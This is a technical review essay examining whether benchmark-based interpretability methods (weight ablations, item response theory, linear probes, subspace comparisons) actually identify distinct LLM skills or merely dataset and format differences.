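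The full matrix of Llama scores in the paper's appendix does not match these accuracies. It lists the AIS of quantitative reasoning as 0.060 for GSM8K and 0.070 for NQ-Open, but the formula gives 0.04 and 0.24. NQ-Open still scores higher in the matrix, but by only 0.01 instead of 0.20. Kim and colleagues give no other raw accuracies for ablated models, so readers can't recalculate the remaining scores, and small differences in the matrix are weak evidence.

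### Benchmark names and ability scores

Kim and colleagues conclude from the matrix that every benchmark draws on several abilities, and that benchmarks with similar labels can draw on different mixtures of them. Six of the ten benchmarks have a name or stated purpose that matches one of the ten abilities fairly closely. For each of the six, the table shows where that ability ranks among the ten by effect on Llama's score.

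| Benchmark | Corresponding ability | AIS | Rank out of 10 | Ability with the largest AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench Logical Deduction | Deductive | 0.068 | 2 | Quantitative (0.069) |
| NQ-Open | Stored facts | 0.086 | 4 | Spatial (0.094) |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense | 0.034 | 4 (tied) | Inductive (0.041) |
| LogiQA | Deductive | 0.019 | 5 | Commonsense and temporal (0.033) |
| GSM8K | Quantitative | 0.060 | 6 (tied) | Stored facts (0.091) |
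| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense | 0.026 | 9 (tied) | Inductive (0.064) |

The corresponding ability never ranks first. Its average rank is 5.25, with ties counted at their midpoint, compared with an expected 5.5 if the labels were assigned at random. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the matrix shows almost no sign of a connection between a benchmark's name and the weights that matter for it.

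Kim and colleagues read this as evidence that the benchmarks may not measure what their names suggest, but it could equally be evidence about the ablations. If zeroing the "commonsense" weights does not remove commonsense, there is no reason to expect the CommonsenseQA score to fall further than it does after any other ablation. Logical Deduction is the best case for the method, since deductive reasoning is a close second there. Its problems involve ordering objects from a list of clues, so quantitative reasoning plausibly contributes too.

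The benchmark's format is a better guide to the size of the scores. Four benchmarks require the model to write an answer: GSM8K, NQ-Open and two programming sets, HumanEval and MBPP. Their scores, averaged over the ten ablations, range from 0.07 to 0.19, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 for the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Kim and colleagues attribute the high scores on the programming sets to the broad range of skills that coding needs. But all ten ablations did similar damage on MBPP, between 0.09 and 0.13. That would also happen if each ablation degraded the model generally, because a single wrong symbol can make a program fail its tests.

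Some scores are negative. Kim and colleagues report that accuracy on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, rose by 1–2 percentage points after they removed the weights for stored facts, semantic relationships or quantitative reasoning. They found a similar gain on WinoGrande, in which the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. They think outside knowledge leads the model to plausible answers that don't follow from the text. They may be right, but the matrix implies much smaller gains. The most negative LogiQA score is −0.0098. Even a model with perfect baseline accuracy is only 75 points above chance on a four-option test, so the gain can't exceed 0.75 points. For WinoGrande the limit is under 0.1 points. Noise could easily produce changes of this size.

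### Agreement between the three models

If the ablations detect something about the benchmarks, different models should have similar ability profiles. Kim and colleagues rescaled each profile so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1, and compared pairs of models using the Jensen–Shannon similarity:

similarity = 1 − ½ [KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m)]

Here p and q are the two profiles, each scaled to add up to 1, and m is their average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. With base-2 logarithms, the similarity can range from 0 to 1. The measured values were between 0.53 and 0.89, with a mean of 0.64, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the three models have broadly consistent profiles.

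The 0.5 they use as a reference line is not what unrelated profiles would score. Suppose one model's ten scores rise in equal steps from 0 to 1 and another's fall in equal steps from 1 to 0. The average m is then 0.1 for every ability, each divergence is 0.365, and the similarity is 1 − 0.365 = 0.635. Two models with exactly opposite ability rankings can therefore reach the reported mean. A rank correlation would be easier to interpret, because it is near 0 for unrelated profiles and −1 for opposite ones.

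### What the expert labels can validate

Kim and colleagues asked ten volunteers, all postgraduate students or early-career researchers, to check the questions that o4-mini had written. Each volunteer read 50 questions, five for each of ten abilities, and chose which ability each question needed. They chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time. Agreement ranged from 74% to 100% across the abilities.

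This is good evidence that people see the questions as tests of the intended abilities, but it doesn't establish that a model needs ten different sets of weights to answer them. The volunteers could also have relied on the template. A sample item for analogical reasoning asks which option "best completes the analogy", which reveals the label. Gradients can reflect such recurring phrases as easily as the reasoning.

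The volunteers judged the type of question, and Kim and colleagues don't report checking the answers. One of the examples they gave o4-mini to imitate has a wrong answer. In it, Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Charlie's teacher, but the option marked correct is that Alice is Charlie's grandmother.

All 20,000 questions have the same four-option format and come from the same model, so each of the ten selections may include weights that handle these common features. Scoring by |gradient × weight| adds to the overlap, because a very large weight can score highly on any dataset. Kim and colleagues refer to distinct clusters of weights but don't report how many weights the ten selections share. However, shared weights for choosing among options can't fully explain the ablation results, since the ablations did the most damage on benchmarks without options.

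Two further tests would help to separate ability-specific damage from general damage. One is to run the ten ablated models on all ten sets of diagnostic questions. If the selection worked, removing the weights selected for one ability should lower scores most on that ability's questions. The other is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen weights. The paper and its appendices report neither test, so the finding that benchmarks mix abilities depends on Kim and colleagues' assumption that the selected weights match the abilities.

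### Inferring abilities from the answers of many models

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), compares how 100 models answered more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using the models' weights or activations. Six of the benchmarks usually serve as tests of general reasoning and ten as tests of safety, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests.

The method extends item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse tests taken by people. It estimates how able each test-taker is, how hard each question is, and how well the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The multidimensional version allows more than one ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives the standard form:

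P(model m answers question j correctly) = σ(a_j · θ_m + d_j)

The vector θ_m contains the model's abilities, a_j contains the weight of each ability for the question, and d_j is higher for easier questions. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5.

Suppose there are two abilities, reasoning and safety, and d is 0 for every question. Model A has abilities (1, −1) and model B has (−1, 1). On a question with weights (2, 0), only reasoning counts, so A succeeds with probability σ(2) = 0.88 and B with probability 0.12. Weights of (0, 2) reverse the two results. On a question with weights (1, 1), each model's strength offsets its weakness, so both succeed with probability 0.5. A benchmark full of such questions would give the two models the same expected score even though their abilities differ.

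In practice, researchers know only which answers were right and wrong, so they look for the abilities and weights that best explain this pattern. Ai2 did not specify what each benchmark was supposed to measure, and the analysis produced two dominant dimensions. One was associated with the reasoning benchmarks and the other with most of the safety benchmarks. Repeating the analysis from scratch gave the same two dimensions.

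Ai2 then correlated each model's estimated abilities with its benchmark scores:

| Benchmark | Usual purpose | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The minus signs on the safety dimension are arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both an ability and its weights leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Ai2 describes strong performance on HarmBench as an indication of safety.

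BBQ is the clearest mismatch. It is meant to measure whether models rely on social stereotypes, but its scores correlate with reasoning ability and are almost unrelated to the safety dimension. In one item, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber. To answer without relying on a stereotype about age, the model has to keep track of who is who and stick to the evidence in the text. A model that fails at this loses points whether or not it is biased.

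WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computer systems, and it treats a lack of that knowledge as a good result. Models that reason better therefore do worse by this standard.

Ai2 also found that a single benchmark can mix different kinds of question. Most of HarmBench's questions align with the safety dimension, but its requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, are much less related to it. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that check for excessive refusal, and the harmless ones lean towards reasoning. Averaging a model's activations over all 2,250 prompts would combine two kinds of item that differ even in their patterns of right and wrong answers.

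### Whether the two methods agree

Ai2 and Kim et al. agree that a benchmark can depend on abilities other than the one in its name. But Ai2 found a much closer match between names and abilities than Kim et al. did. In Ai2's results, all six reasoning benchmarks and six of the ten safety benchmarks aligned with their stated purpose.

This difference has a lot to do with how finely each method divides abilities. Ai2's analysis has only two dimensions, so MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (puzzles told as stories) both count as general reasoning. It can't show whether a mathematics benchmark depends more on calculation or on reading, which is the kind of distinction Kim and colleagues were trying to make.

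The two methods also measure different things. Item response theory detects abilities through differences between models. If models that are better at arithmetic are nearly always better at reading too, the two skills will merge into one dimension, even if every model handles them with separate weights, so a single dimension doesn't imply a single mechanism inside a model. BenchMIRT can therefore cast doubt on whether a benchmark measures the skill it is named after, but it can't identify how a given model answers an item.

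The names of the dimensions are also interpretations. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) objects that exploratory analyses of this kind extract dimensions from the data and name them afterwards, so the data can't disprove them. It proposes specifying in advance which questions should depend on which ability, then testing whether the answers fit. Ai2 acknowledges that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. With ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks as input, it isn't surprising that the analysis produced safety and reasoning dimensions.

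Some evidence suggests that the dimensions capture more than noise. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the answers Ai2 had held back, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. The plain average score, though, was slightly better for ranking models on unseen questions. The 100 models are also few for an analysis of 34,000 questions, and all of them date from March 2025 or earlier. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. They found that the estimation methods able to handle large benchmarks can give unreliable results for individual questions when there are few models or their abilities don't follow a bell curve.

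### Benchmarks that share a format

A larger comparison, using a simpler method, supports the result for BBQ. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. If the labels are right, benchmarks with the same label should rank the models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels.

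BBQ accuracy failed this test. On average, it correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues give an example of why this might happen. A passage states that Maria and John often go to the gym, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

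Desai and colleagues also found that knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were hard to tell apart. For pairs of benchmarks, they compared predicting the models' answers from one shared ability with predicting them from two separate abilities. Using separate abilities raised AUROC by an average of 0.011 when a knowledge benchmark was paired with a reasoning benchmark, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning benchmarks. By this measure, two reasoning benchmarks have less in common than a reasoning benchmark has with a knowledge benchmark. They caution that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a model's scores on everything and make distinct skills look alike.

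Some labels proved accurate. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, matched other benchmarks for excessive refusal far better than it matched reasoning, knowledge or comprehension benchmarks. It targets a narrow behaviour, which may be easier to isolate than something as broad as reasoning.

Desai and colleagues then asked whether benchmarks resemble each other because they test the same concept or because they collect and score answers the same way. They sorted the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, written answers compared with a key, and written answers graded by another language model. In a regression on the correlations between benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they reduced the formats to two, graded by a model or not, the coefficient for format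 rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept vanished. But several of the benchmarks graded by a model are about refusal, so this regression can't cleanly separate the effect of format from that of concept.

A multiple-choice refusal benchmark is more informative because it tests refusal in a different format from the refusal benchmarks with written answers. It ranked the models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like those refusal benchmarks. Similarly, among the bias benchmarks, BBQ's gender questions ranked the models more like its race questions than like another benchmark's gender questions.

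## When a classifier separates benchmarks by their activations, has it found a skill or a dataset?

A linear probe that separates two benchmarks may be detecting the skills they are named after, or mostly a difference in layout, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. If each skill has only one benchmark, both explanations predict the same accuracy. Researchers have tried to distinguish between these explanations using random labels, regression and comparisons across many models.

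### Controls with random labels

Hewitt and Liang introduced the best-known check on linear probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A classifier can succeed at this by reading the part of speech from the activations, or by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag from the training examples.

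Hewitt and Liang measured memorisation with a control task. Each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the classifier has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Classifier on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
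|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two classifiers were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer also did nearly as well on random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang found that the linear classifier was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) but more selective (31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so part of that layer's higher accuracy may come from memorised tags.

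Later work questioned the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal model for the task only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based method that scored 74.48% on a control task, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. It had the worst selectivity of the methods compared, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper traces this contradiction to the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the classifier. That assumption fails if words are easier to identify from some activations than from others, as seems to be the case with ELMo's two layers.

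Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. This inference is too strong when the property is a skill and the examples of each skill come from a separate benchmark. Suppose a researcher uses three benchmarks, one for each of three kinds of reasoning, and wants to add a control task. The researcher can assign the random labels in two ways.

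The researcher can give every item its own random label. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the same words occur in the training and test text, so memorised tags help. Benchmark items don't repeat, so memorised labels don't help with new items, and control accuracy will be about 33%. A classifier with 100% accuracy on the real labels then has a selectivity of 67 points, even if it only detects how many answer options an item has.

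The researcher can also randomly assign each of the three datasets its own label, shared by all its items. This only renames the classes in the original task, so control accuracy will be 100% and selectivity 0, even if the activations encode the reasoning perfectly. With one dataset per skill, the classifier always passes the first control and always fails the second, so neither result shows whether it has found a skill.

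Control tasks can detect a confound if the label varies while the confound stays fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides an example, with classifiers that predict whether an activation vector from a model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) will succeed when patched (copied) into another run. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a classifier could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, which a classifier can predict only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position. All 50 classifiers at the main layers beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have picked up something besides position.

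Shuffling works there because every position has both successes and failures. Shuffling the skill labels within a logic benchmark would change nothing, because every item is labeled "logic".

Using more than one dataset per skill helps. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses two multiple-choice benchmarks for knowledge (BioMixQA and SciQ) and two for reasoning (LogiQA and MathQA). Its classifiers predict the correct answer option rather than the type of benchmark, but a researcher could use the same four sets to train a skill classifier to separate BioMixQA from LogiQA and then test it on SciQ and MathQA. If it succeeded, features found only in the first pair could not explain the result, but it might still be relying on a feature that both reasoning sets share and both knowledge sets lack, such as longer questions.

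### Three benchmarks for three kinds of reasoning

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues used one benchmark per skill because they consider this standard practice. They took 250 items from each of three benchmarks to represent deduction (applying rules to reach a necessary conclusion), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). They used Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model, with its thinking mode switched off.

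| Benchmark | Assigned reasoning type | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive | 4 | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Inductive | 4 | 93.6% |
| αNLI | Abductive | 2 | 91.2% |

The labels come from what each benchmark was meant to test, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the match is imperfect. ARC-Challenge, for example, consists of science questions, many of which a person could answer from memory.

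They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the reasoning type. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32. The three types also formed separate clusters, with an estimated 20.6 dimensions for deduction, 28.5 for induction and 33.6 for abduction. A permutation test, which compares the result with those from 5,000 random shuffles of the labels, gave p < 0.0002.

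Differences between the datasets could produce all of these results, even if the model doesn't contain three kinds of reasoning. The permutation test only shows that the labels are related to the activations in some way. The rise in accuracy across layers isn't evidence of reasoning either. Every prompt follows one template that ends in the same words, so the last token starts out with nearly the same vector for every item. Information about the rest of the prompt, including its layout, has to reach that token through the model's layers.

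To find out what the classifier was using, Sahoo and colleagues tried to remove format information from the activations. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, to predict the activations from each item's source dataset, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted these predictions from the activations and trained a new classifier on the residuals. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the separation is "entirely format-driven".

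### Why the regression leads to chance accuracy

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the regression includes the source dataset as a feature. Each reasoning type comes from one dataset, so source and reasoning type are the same variable under two names. Removing everything source predicts also removes everything reasoning type predicts.

Suppose a unit's activation is 1 whenever the model performs deduction and 0 otherwise, and the model performs deduction on every LogiQA item and on no others. A regression of the activation on source predicts 1 for LogiQA items and 0 for the rest, so every residual is 0. A unit that detects the LogiQA layout also has residuals of 0, so the residuals can't distinguish it from a perfect detector of deduction.

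To prove the general result, let r_i be the residual from an ordinary least squares regression of item i's activation vector, h_i, on the features. The residuals are orthogonal to every feature. Since the features include an indicator for each dataset, the residuals sum to zero within each dataset, so every class average is zero. Including response length changes the individual residuals but not these averages. Including option count changes neither, because the dataset determines it.

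A logistic classifier gives each item a score w·r_i + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. For two datasets A and B of equal size, training looks for the values that make this loss as small as possible:

L = average over A of log(1 + e^−(w·r_i + b)) + average over B of log(1 + e^(w·r_i + b))

The function log(1 + e^x) is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards. The average of a convex function over a set of points is never less than its value at the average point. Because the residuals in each dataset average to zero, so do the terms w·r_i. This gives:

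L ≥ log(1 + e^−b) + log(1 + e^b) ≥ 2 log 2

If all the weights and b are zero, the loss is exactly 2 log 2, so no other weights can do better. Sahoo and colleagues also penalized large weights, which makes zero the only solution. The same argument applies to three equal classes. The classifier gives every item a probability of one third for each class, so its accuracy has to be at chance, whatever the model represents.

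The proof holds exactly for ordinary least squares but only approximately for ridge regression, which leaves a small part of each average behind. For example, with 250 items per dataset, a ridge penalty of 1 and the dataset indicators as the only features, about 0.4% (1/251) of each dataset's average remains. The proof also assumes that the regression and the classifier use the same items. If researchers compute the residuals on all items and then hold some out for testing, small differences between classes remain in the training portion. Because each dataset's residuals add up to about zero across all items, the held-out items differ in the opposite direction, which tends to push accuracy below chance.

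The drop from 100% to 33.5% would therefore have occurred whether the model had three separate reasoning mechanisms or none. The experiment shows that a design with one dataset per skill can't distinguish the skill from the dataset. This supports the paper's warning about using such designs to find skills, but not its claim that format explains the whole separation.

Sahoo and colleagues partly anticipate the objection, writing that including the source may remove genuine signal. They suggest regressing out only option count and response length. That would test those two features more fairly, but it would leave differences in topic and wording, so a classifier that still succeeded could be using those differences or the reasoning.

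Regression is more useful when the label varies within each dataset. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used 40 datasets that each contain grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The researchers trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on all the others. Accuracy was higher when the two datasets had similar sentence lengths, vocabulary or activations. The classifiers still transferred across datasets after the researchers regressed out these similarities. The researchers conclude that the classifiers detect a signal for grammaticality that is common to different grammatical phenomena. The regression could have produced evidence against this conclusion, because the design did not determine in advance whether the result would be at chance or above it.

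### Option counts, written reasoning and steering

Sahoo and colleagues support their conclusion with several other tests. In one, they trained a classifier on the number of answer options alone and report an accuracy of 33.3%. This figure is hard to explain because the number of options is enough to reach 66.7%. Only αNLI has two options, so a classifier can label all 250 of its items correctly, and it gets another 250 of the 750 items right if it labels every four-option item "deductive". A classifier that always gives the same answer would get 33.3%, so there may have been an error in how the option counts were coded or in how the classifier was trained. The paper presents 33.3% as confirmation that option count is easy to exploit, but a result at chance can't confirm that.

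Another test used only LogiQA and ARC-Challenge, which both have four options. The classifier remained near-perfect, so it could separate them without using option count. LogiQA items include a passage, which ARC items usually don't, and the topics also differ. Sahoo and colleagues plausibly attribute the separation to vocabulary, syntax and subject, but a difference in reasoning would give the same result.

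Sahoo and colleagues also examined the model's written reasoning. They wrote a short description of each type of reasoning, for example as applying a known rule to reach a necessary conclusion. They then converted the descriptions and the model's answers into vectors and matched each answer to the most similar description. The assigned type matched the benchmark's type in 42.5% of cases, against 33.3% by chance. They infer that the model uses a largely uniform strategy.

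By the paper's own criterion, this result is evidence against a uniform strategy. According to the method section, agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy to the task. With 750 answers, the standard error under chance is about 1.7 percentage points, so 42.5% is more than five standard errors above 33.3%. The excess doesn't prove that the model adapts its reasoning, because an answer about a logic passage tends to repeat the passage's logical vocabulary. But a single comparison with hand-written descriptions also can't show that the strategy is uniform.

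The last test was steering. Sahoo and colleagues took the direction from one type's average activation to another's and added it to the model's activations at layer 32. They did this on up to 15 items that the model had previously answered wrongly. The model then answered 40.0% of them correctly. With 20 random directions of the same length, the average was 31.7%. They estimate the p-value as

p = (k + 1) / (20 + 1)

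where k is the number of random directions that did at least as well as the targeted one. Five of them did, so p = 6/21 = 0.286.

The random directions are a useful control because they show that almost any push to the activations can correct some answers. A model that switches at random from a wrong answer to one of the three other options will be right a third of the time. But the test is too small to rule out a real effect. If all 15 items were included, 40.0% is six items and 31.7% is 4.75, a difference of just over one item. With 20 random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the targeted direction would have had to correct more answers than every random one to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting wrong answers is also an indirect measure of whether the model has switched from one type of reasoning to another.

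### The same benchmarks in fifty models

If a classifier detects something specific to one model, the result shouldn't carry over to others. *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* (Kim and Lee, 2026) compares 50 models from six architecture families on three benchmarks: MMLU, MedQA (questions from medical licensing exams) and AGIEval (questions from university entrance and professional exams). For each benchmark and model, Kim and Lee find a small set of directions along which a linear classifier can separate correct answers from incorrect ones, rather than one benchmark from another. They call the space spanned by these directions a readout subspace.

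Within one model, researchers often compare two subspaces using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) used these angles to compare classifiers for different language tasks. The angles don't depend on which basis represents each subspace, and the two classifiers don't need to be trained on the same items.

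*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) turns the angles θ_1 to θ_k into a single number:

overlap = (cos²θ_1 + … + cos²θ_k) / k

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones, which have only right angles between them. For example, the floor and one wall of a room meet in a line, so the smallest angle between these two planes is 0°. The other angle is 90°, so their overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

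Principal angles can't compare subspaces from two different models, because the fifth coordinate in one model has no connection to the fifth in another, and the models may have different numbers of coordinates. Kim and Lee therefore use a measure that doesn't depend on the coordinates, which they call Gram cosine. A Gram matrix is a table of the inner products between all pairs of vectors in a set. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Rotating the whole set changes the coordinates but not the table. Gram cosine is the cosine between two such tables, each treated as a long list of numbers. It is 1 if the tables are proportional.

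The readout subspaces of different models had a Gram cosine of up to 0.87 on the same benchmark, compared with about 0.001 for a random baseline, but were nearly orthogonal on different benchmarks. Kim and Lee conclude that the benchmark determines the readout subspace far more than the model does, though they also report some overlap between benchmarks with similar cognitive demands.

The agreement between models is strong evidence that the subspaces reflect something systematic. But all 50 models received the same items, so the agreement could come from the skill being tested or from any other property of the items. If the correct option in one benchmark tends to be longer or more cautiously worded than the wrong ones, every model's activations can reflect that difference. The result is about benchmarks, and drawing a conclusion about skills would require at least two benchmarks that test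 the same skill.

The multiple-choice format alone can't explain the near-orthogonality across benchmarks, because all three use it, but differences in the number or length of the options could. Topic is a less straightforward explanation here than in the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, because correct and incorrect answers in MedQA are all about medicine. But the signs of a correct answer may still depend on the topic. For example, the right option fits a patient's symptoms in MedQA and a rule in a law question. Differences in the wording of the wrong options, the difficulty of the items and the skills they require could also explain the result.

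Three benchmarks give only three pairs to compare, so the link to cognitive demands is hard to test. MMLU includes several medical subjects, so any overlap with MedQA could come from shared medical content rather than similar cognitive demands. Comparing law and medicine questions within MMLU would help. If their readout subspaces differed as much as those of two separate benchmarks, topic would be enough to explain the result.

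*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) measured the cosines between directions for correct answers on ARC-Challenge, MMLU's biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17. ARC-Challenge and MMLU biology both consist of multiple-choice science questions, yet their directions were clearly related only in Qwen-2.5-7B, with a cosine of 0.31. If science question answering were one skill with one direction, the two should agree much more closely. The data support the paper's conclusion that there is no single general direction for correctness.

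However, low cosines do not establish that the benchmarks use separate skills, because nearly all random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical size of the cosine between two random directions is 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Lee and colleagues describe how this weakened an earlier argument that orthogonal directions reveal separable concepts, since random concepts can be nearly orthogonal too. A cosine of 0.31 is much larger than is typical for random directions and may indicate that the benchmarks share something.

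Noise in the estimated directions also lowers the cosine between benchmarks. If researchers estimate a direction twice from different items in the same benchmark, the two estimates won't match exactly. A cosine of 0.3 between benchmarks would mean little overlap if those two estimates had a cosine of 0.95 with each other, but considerable overlap if they had a cosine of only 0.4. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* ran a similar check by resampling its data, and found that the subspaces were stable and far more alike than random ones.

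Two orthogonal directions can even give the same classification. If two coordinates always have equal values in the data, a classifier that uses only the first gives every item the same score as one that uses only the second, although their directions have a cosine of 0. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* therefore studies a cosine that accounts for how activations vary together. Earlier work had found that this measure almost perfectly predicts how well a classifier transfers to new data (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect). The paper extends the finding to more models, layers and concepts, and derives the conditions under which it holds. A transfer test may be more informative about shared skills than an angle. A researcher would train a classifier to recognise correct answers on one benchmark and measure its accuracy on another.

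Low similarity can also arise when only the format differs. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied function vectors, which summarise a task that a model has picked up from examples in its prompt. Vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same concept were nearly orthogonal. Vectors from two benchmarks can therefore be nearly orthogonal even if the benchmarks share a concept. A difference in format is a less likely explanation in Kim and Lee's study, because the benchmarks there share a multiple-choice format.

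Other methods find more in common between tasks. *DecodeShare* (2026) pooled activations from models generating answers on several tasks and looked for the directions that account for most of the variation. A few tasks were enough to recover most of the subspace obtained from all of them. This is compatible with Kim and Lee's result, because the directions along which activations vary most may reflect general features of producing text and need not separate right answers from wrong ones.

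Kim and Lee also found that their classifiers were at least as accurate as the models' own answers, so the readout subspace may hold information that the model doesn't use when it answers. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model answered questions about the time between two dates. A classifier recovered the day of the year almost perfectly from one layer, but ablating the direction the classifier used had no effect on the model's answers. Ablating a different, four-dimensional subspace of the same layer made performance collapse.

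### A single direction between reasoning and recall

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make one of the more convincing cases that a benchmark contrast can reveal a skill. They took activations at the last token of each question and subtracted the average for questions that mostly require recall from the average for questions that mostly require reasoning. They used models with 7 to 9 billion weights from four families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2.

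GPT-4o scored every question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 0 (recall) to 1 (reasoning). Questions above 0.5 went into the reasoning group and the rest into the recall group. Each of the other datasets went entirely into one group or the other. PopQA asks for facts about people, places and works, MGSM is a multilingual version of GSM8K, and C-Eval is a collection of exam questions in Chinese. The table also shows the effect of steering Llama 3 8B along the direction.

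| Dataset | Group | Answer format | Accuracy before steering | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, score above 0.5 | Reasoning | Multiple choice | 24.2% | 33.5% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | Written | 49.0% | 53.1% |
| MGSM | Reasoning | Written | 28.5% | 34.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, score 0.5 or less | Recall | Multiple choice | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| PopQA | Recall | Written | 33.4% | 35.6% |
| C-Eval, humanities | Recall | Multiple choice | 45.2% | 47.4% |

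This design is much better than using one benchmark per skill. Both groups contain multiple-choice and written questions, and both include languages other than English, so neither answer format nor language alone can explain the separation. The split within MMLU-Pro is the cleanest comparison because the items come from one benchmark and share a layout. In all four models, the same direction separated the reasoning datasets from the recall datasets.

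Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern well either. The reasoning half of MMLU-Pro was harder than the recall half for every model. But Llama 3 did better on GSM8K than on PopQA, and the gap was even larger for Gemma 2, which scored 61.9% on GSM8K and 29.2% on PopQA. If the direction only tracked difficulty, GSM8K should have been on the same side as PopQA or beyond it.

A more serious alternative is that the direction detects whether a question calls for a calculation. GSM8K and MGSM consist of arithmetic word problems, and the MMLU-Pro questions that GPT-4o rates as reasoning-intensive probably involve calculation more often than the others, so such a direction would separate all of these datasets too. Hong and colleagues report that reasoning questions from different subjects, such as physics and history, fall on the same side of the boundary. This counts against subject as the explanation,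 but a history question that requires reasoning may also involve dates or quantities. Hong and colleagues also compute their direction from the pooled groups, so its separation of GSM8K from PopQA doesn't show that it works on datasets that weren't used to compute it.

They also claim that the direction measures a gradual scale rather than just separating two groups. In MMLU-Pro, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's score of 0.840 in Llama 3 and 0.752 in Mistral. But they used the same scores to divide the questions into the groups that define the direction. If a direction separated two equally large groups perfectly but ordered the questions randomly within each group, the rank correlation would be 0.75, and it could be as high as 0.87 if GPT-4o used only a few different scores. Calculating the correlation separately within each group would be a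 better test of whether the scale is gradual.

Hong and colleagues found that the programming benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval fall near the boundary between the groups. They take this as further support, because programming requires both reasoning and recall. But a direction that has nothing to do with programming could also put code near the middle.

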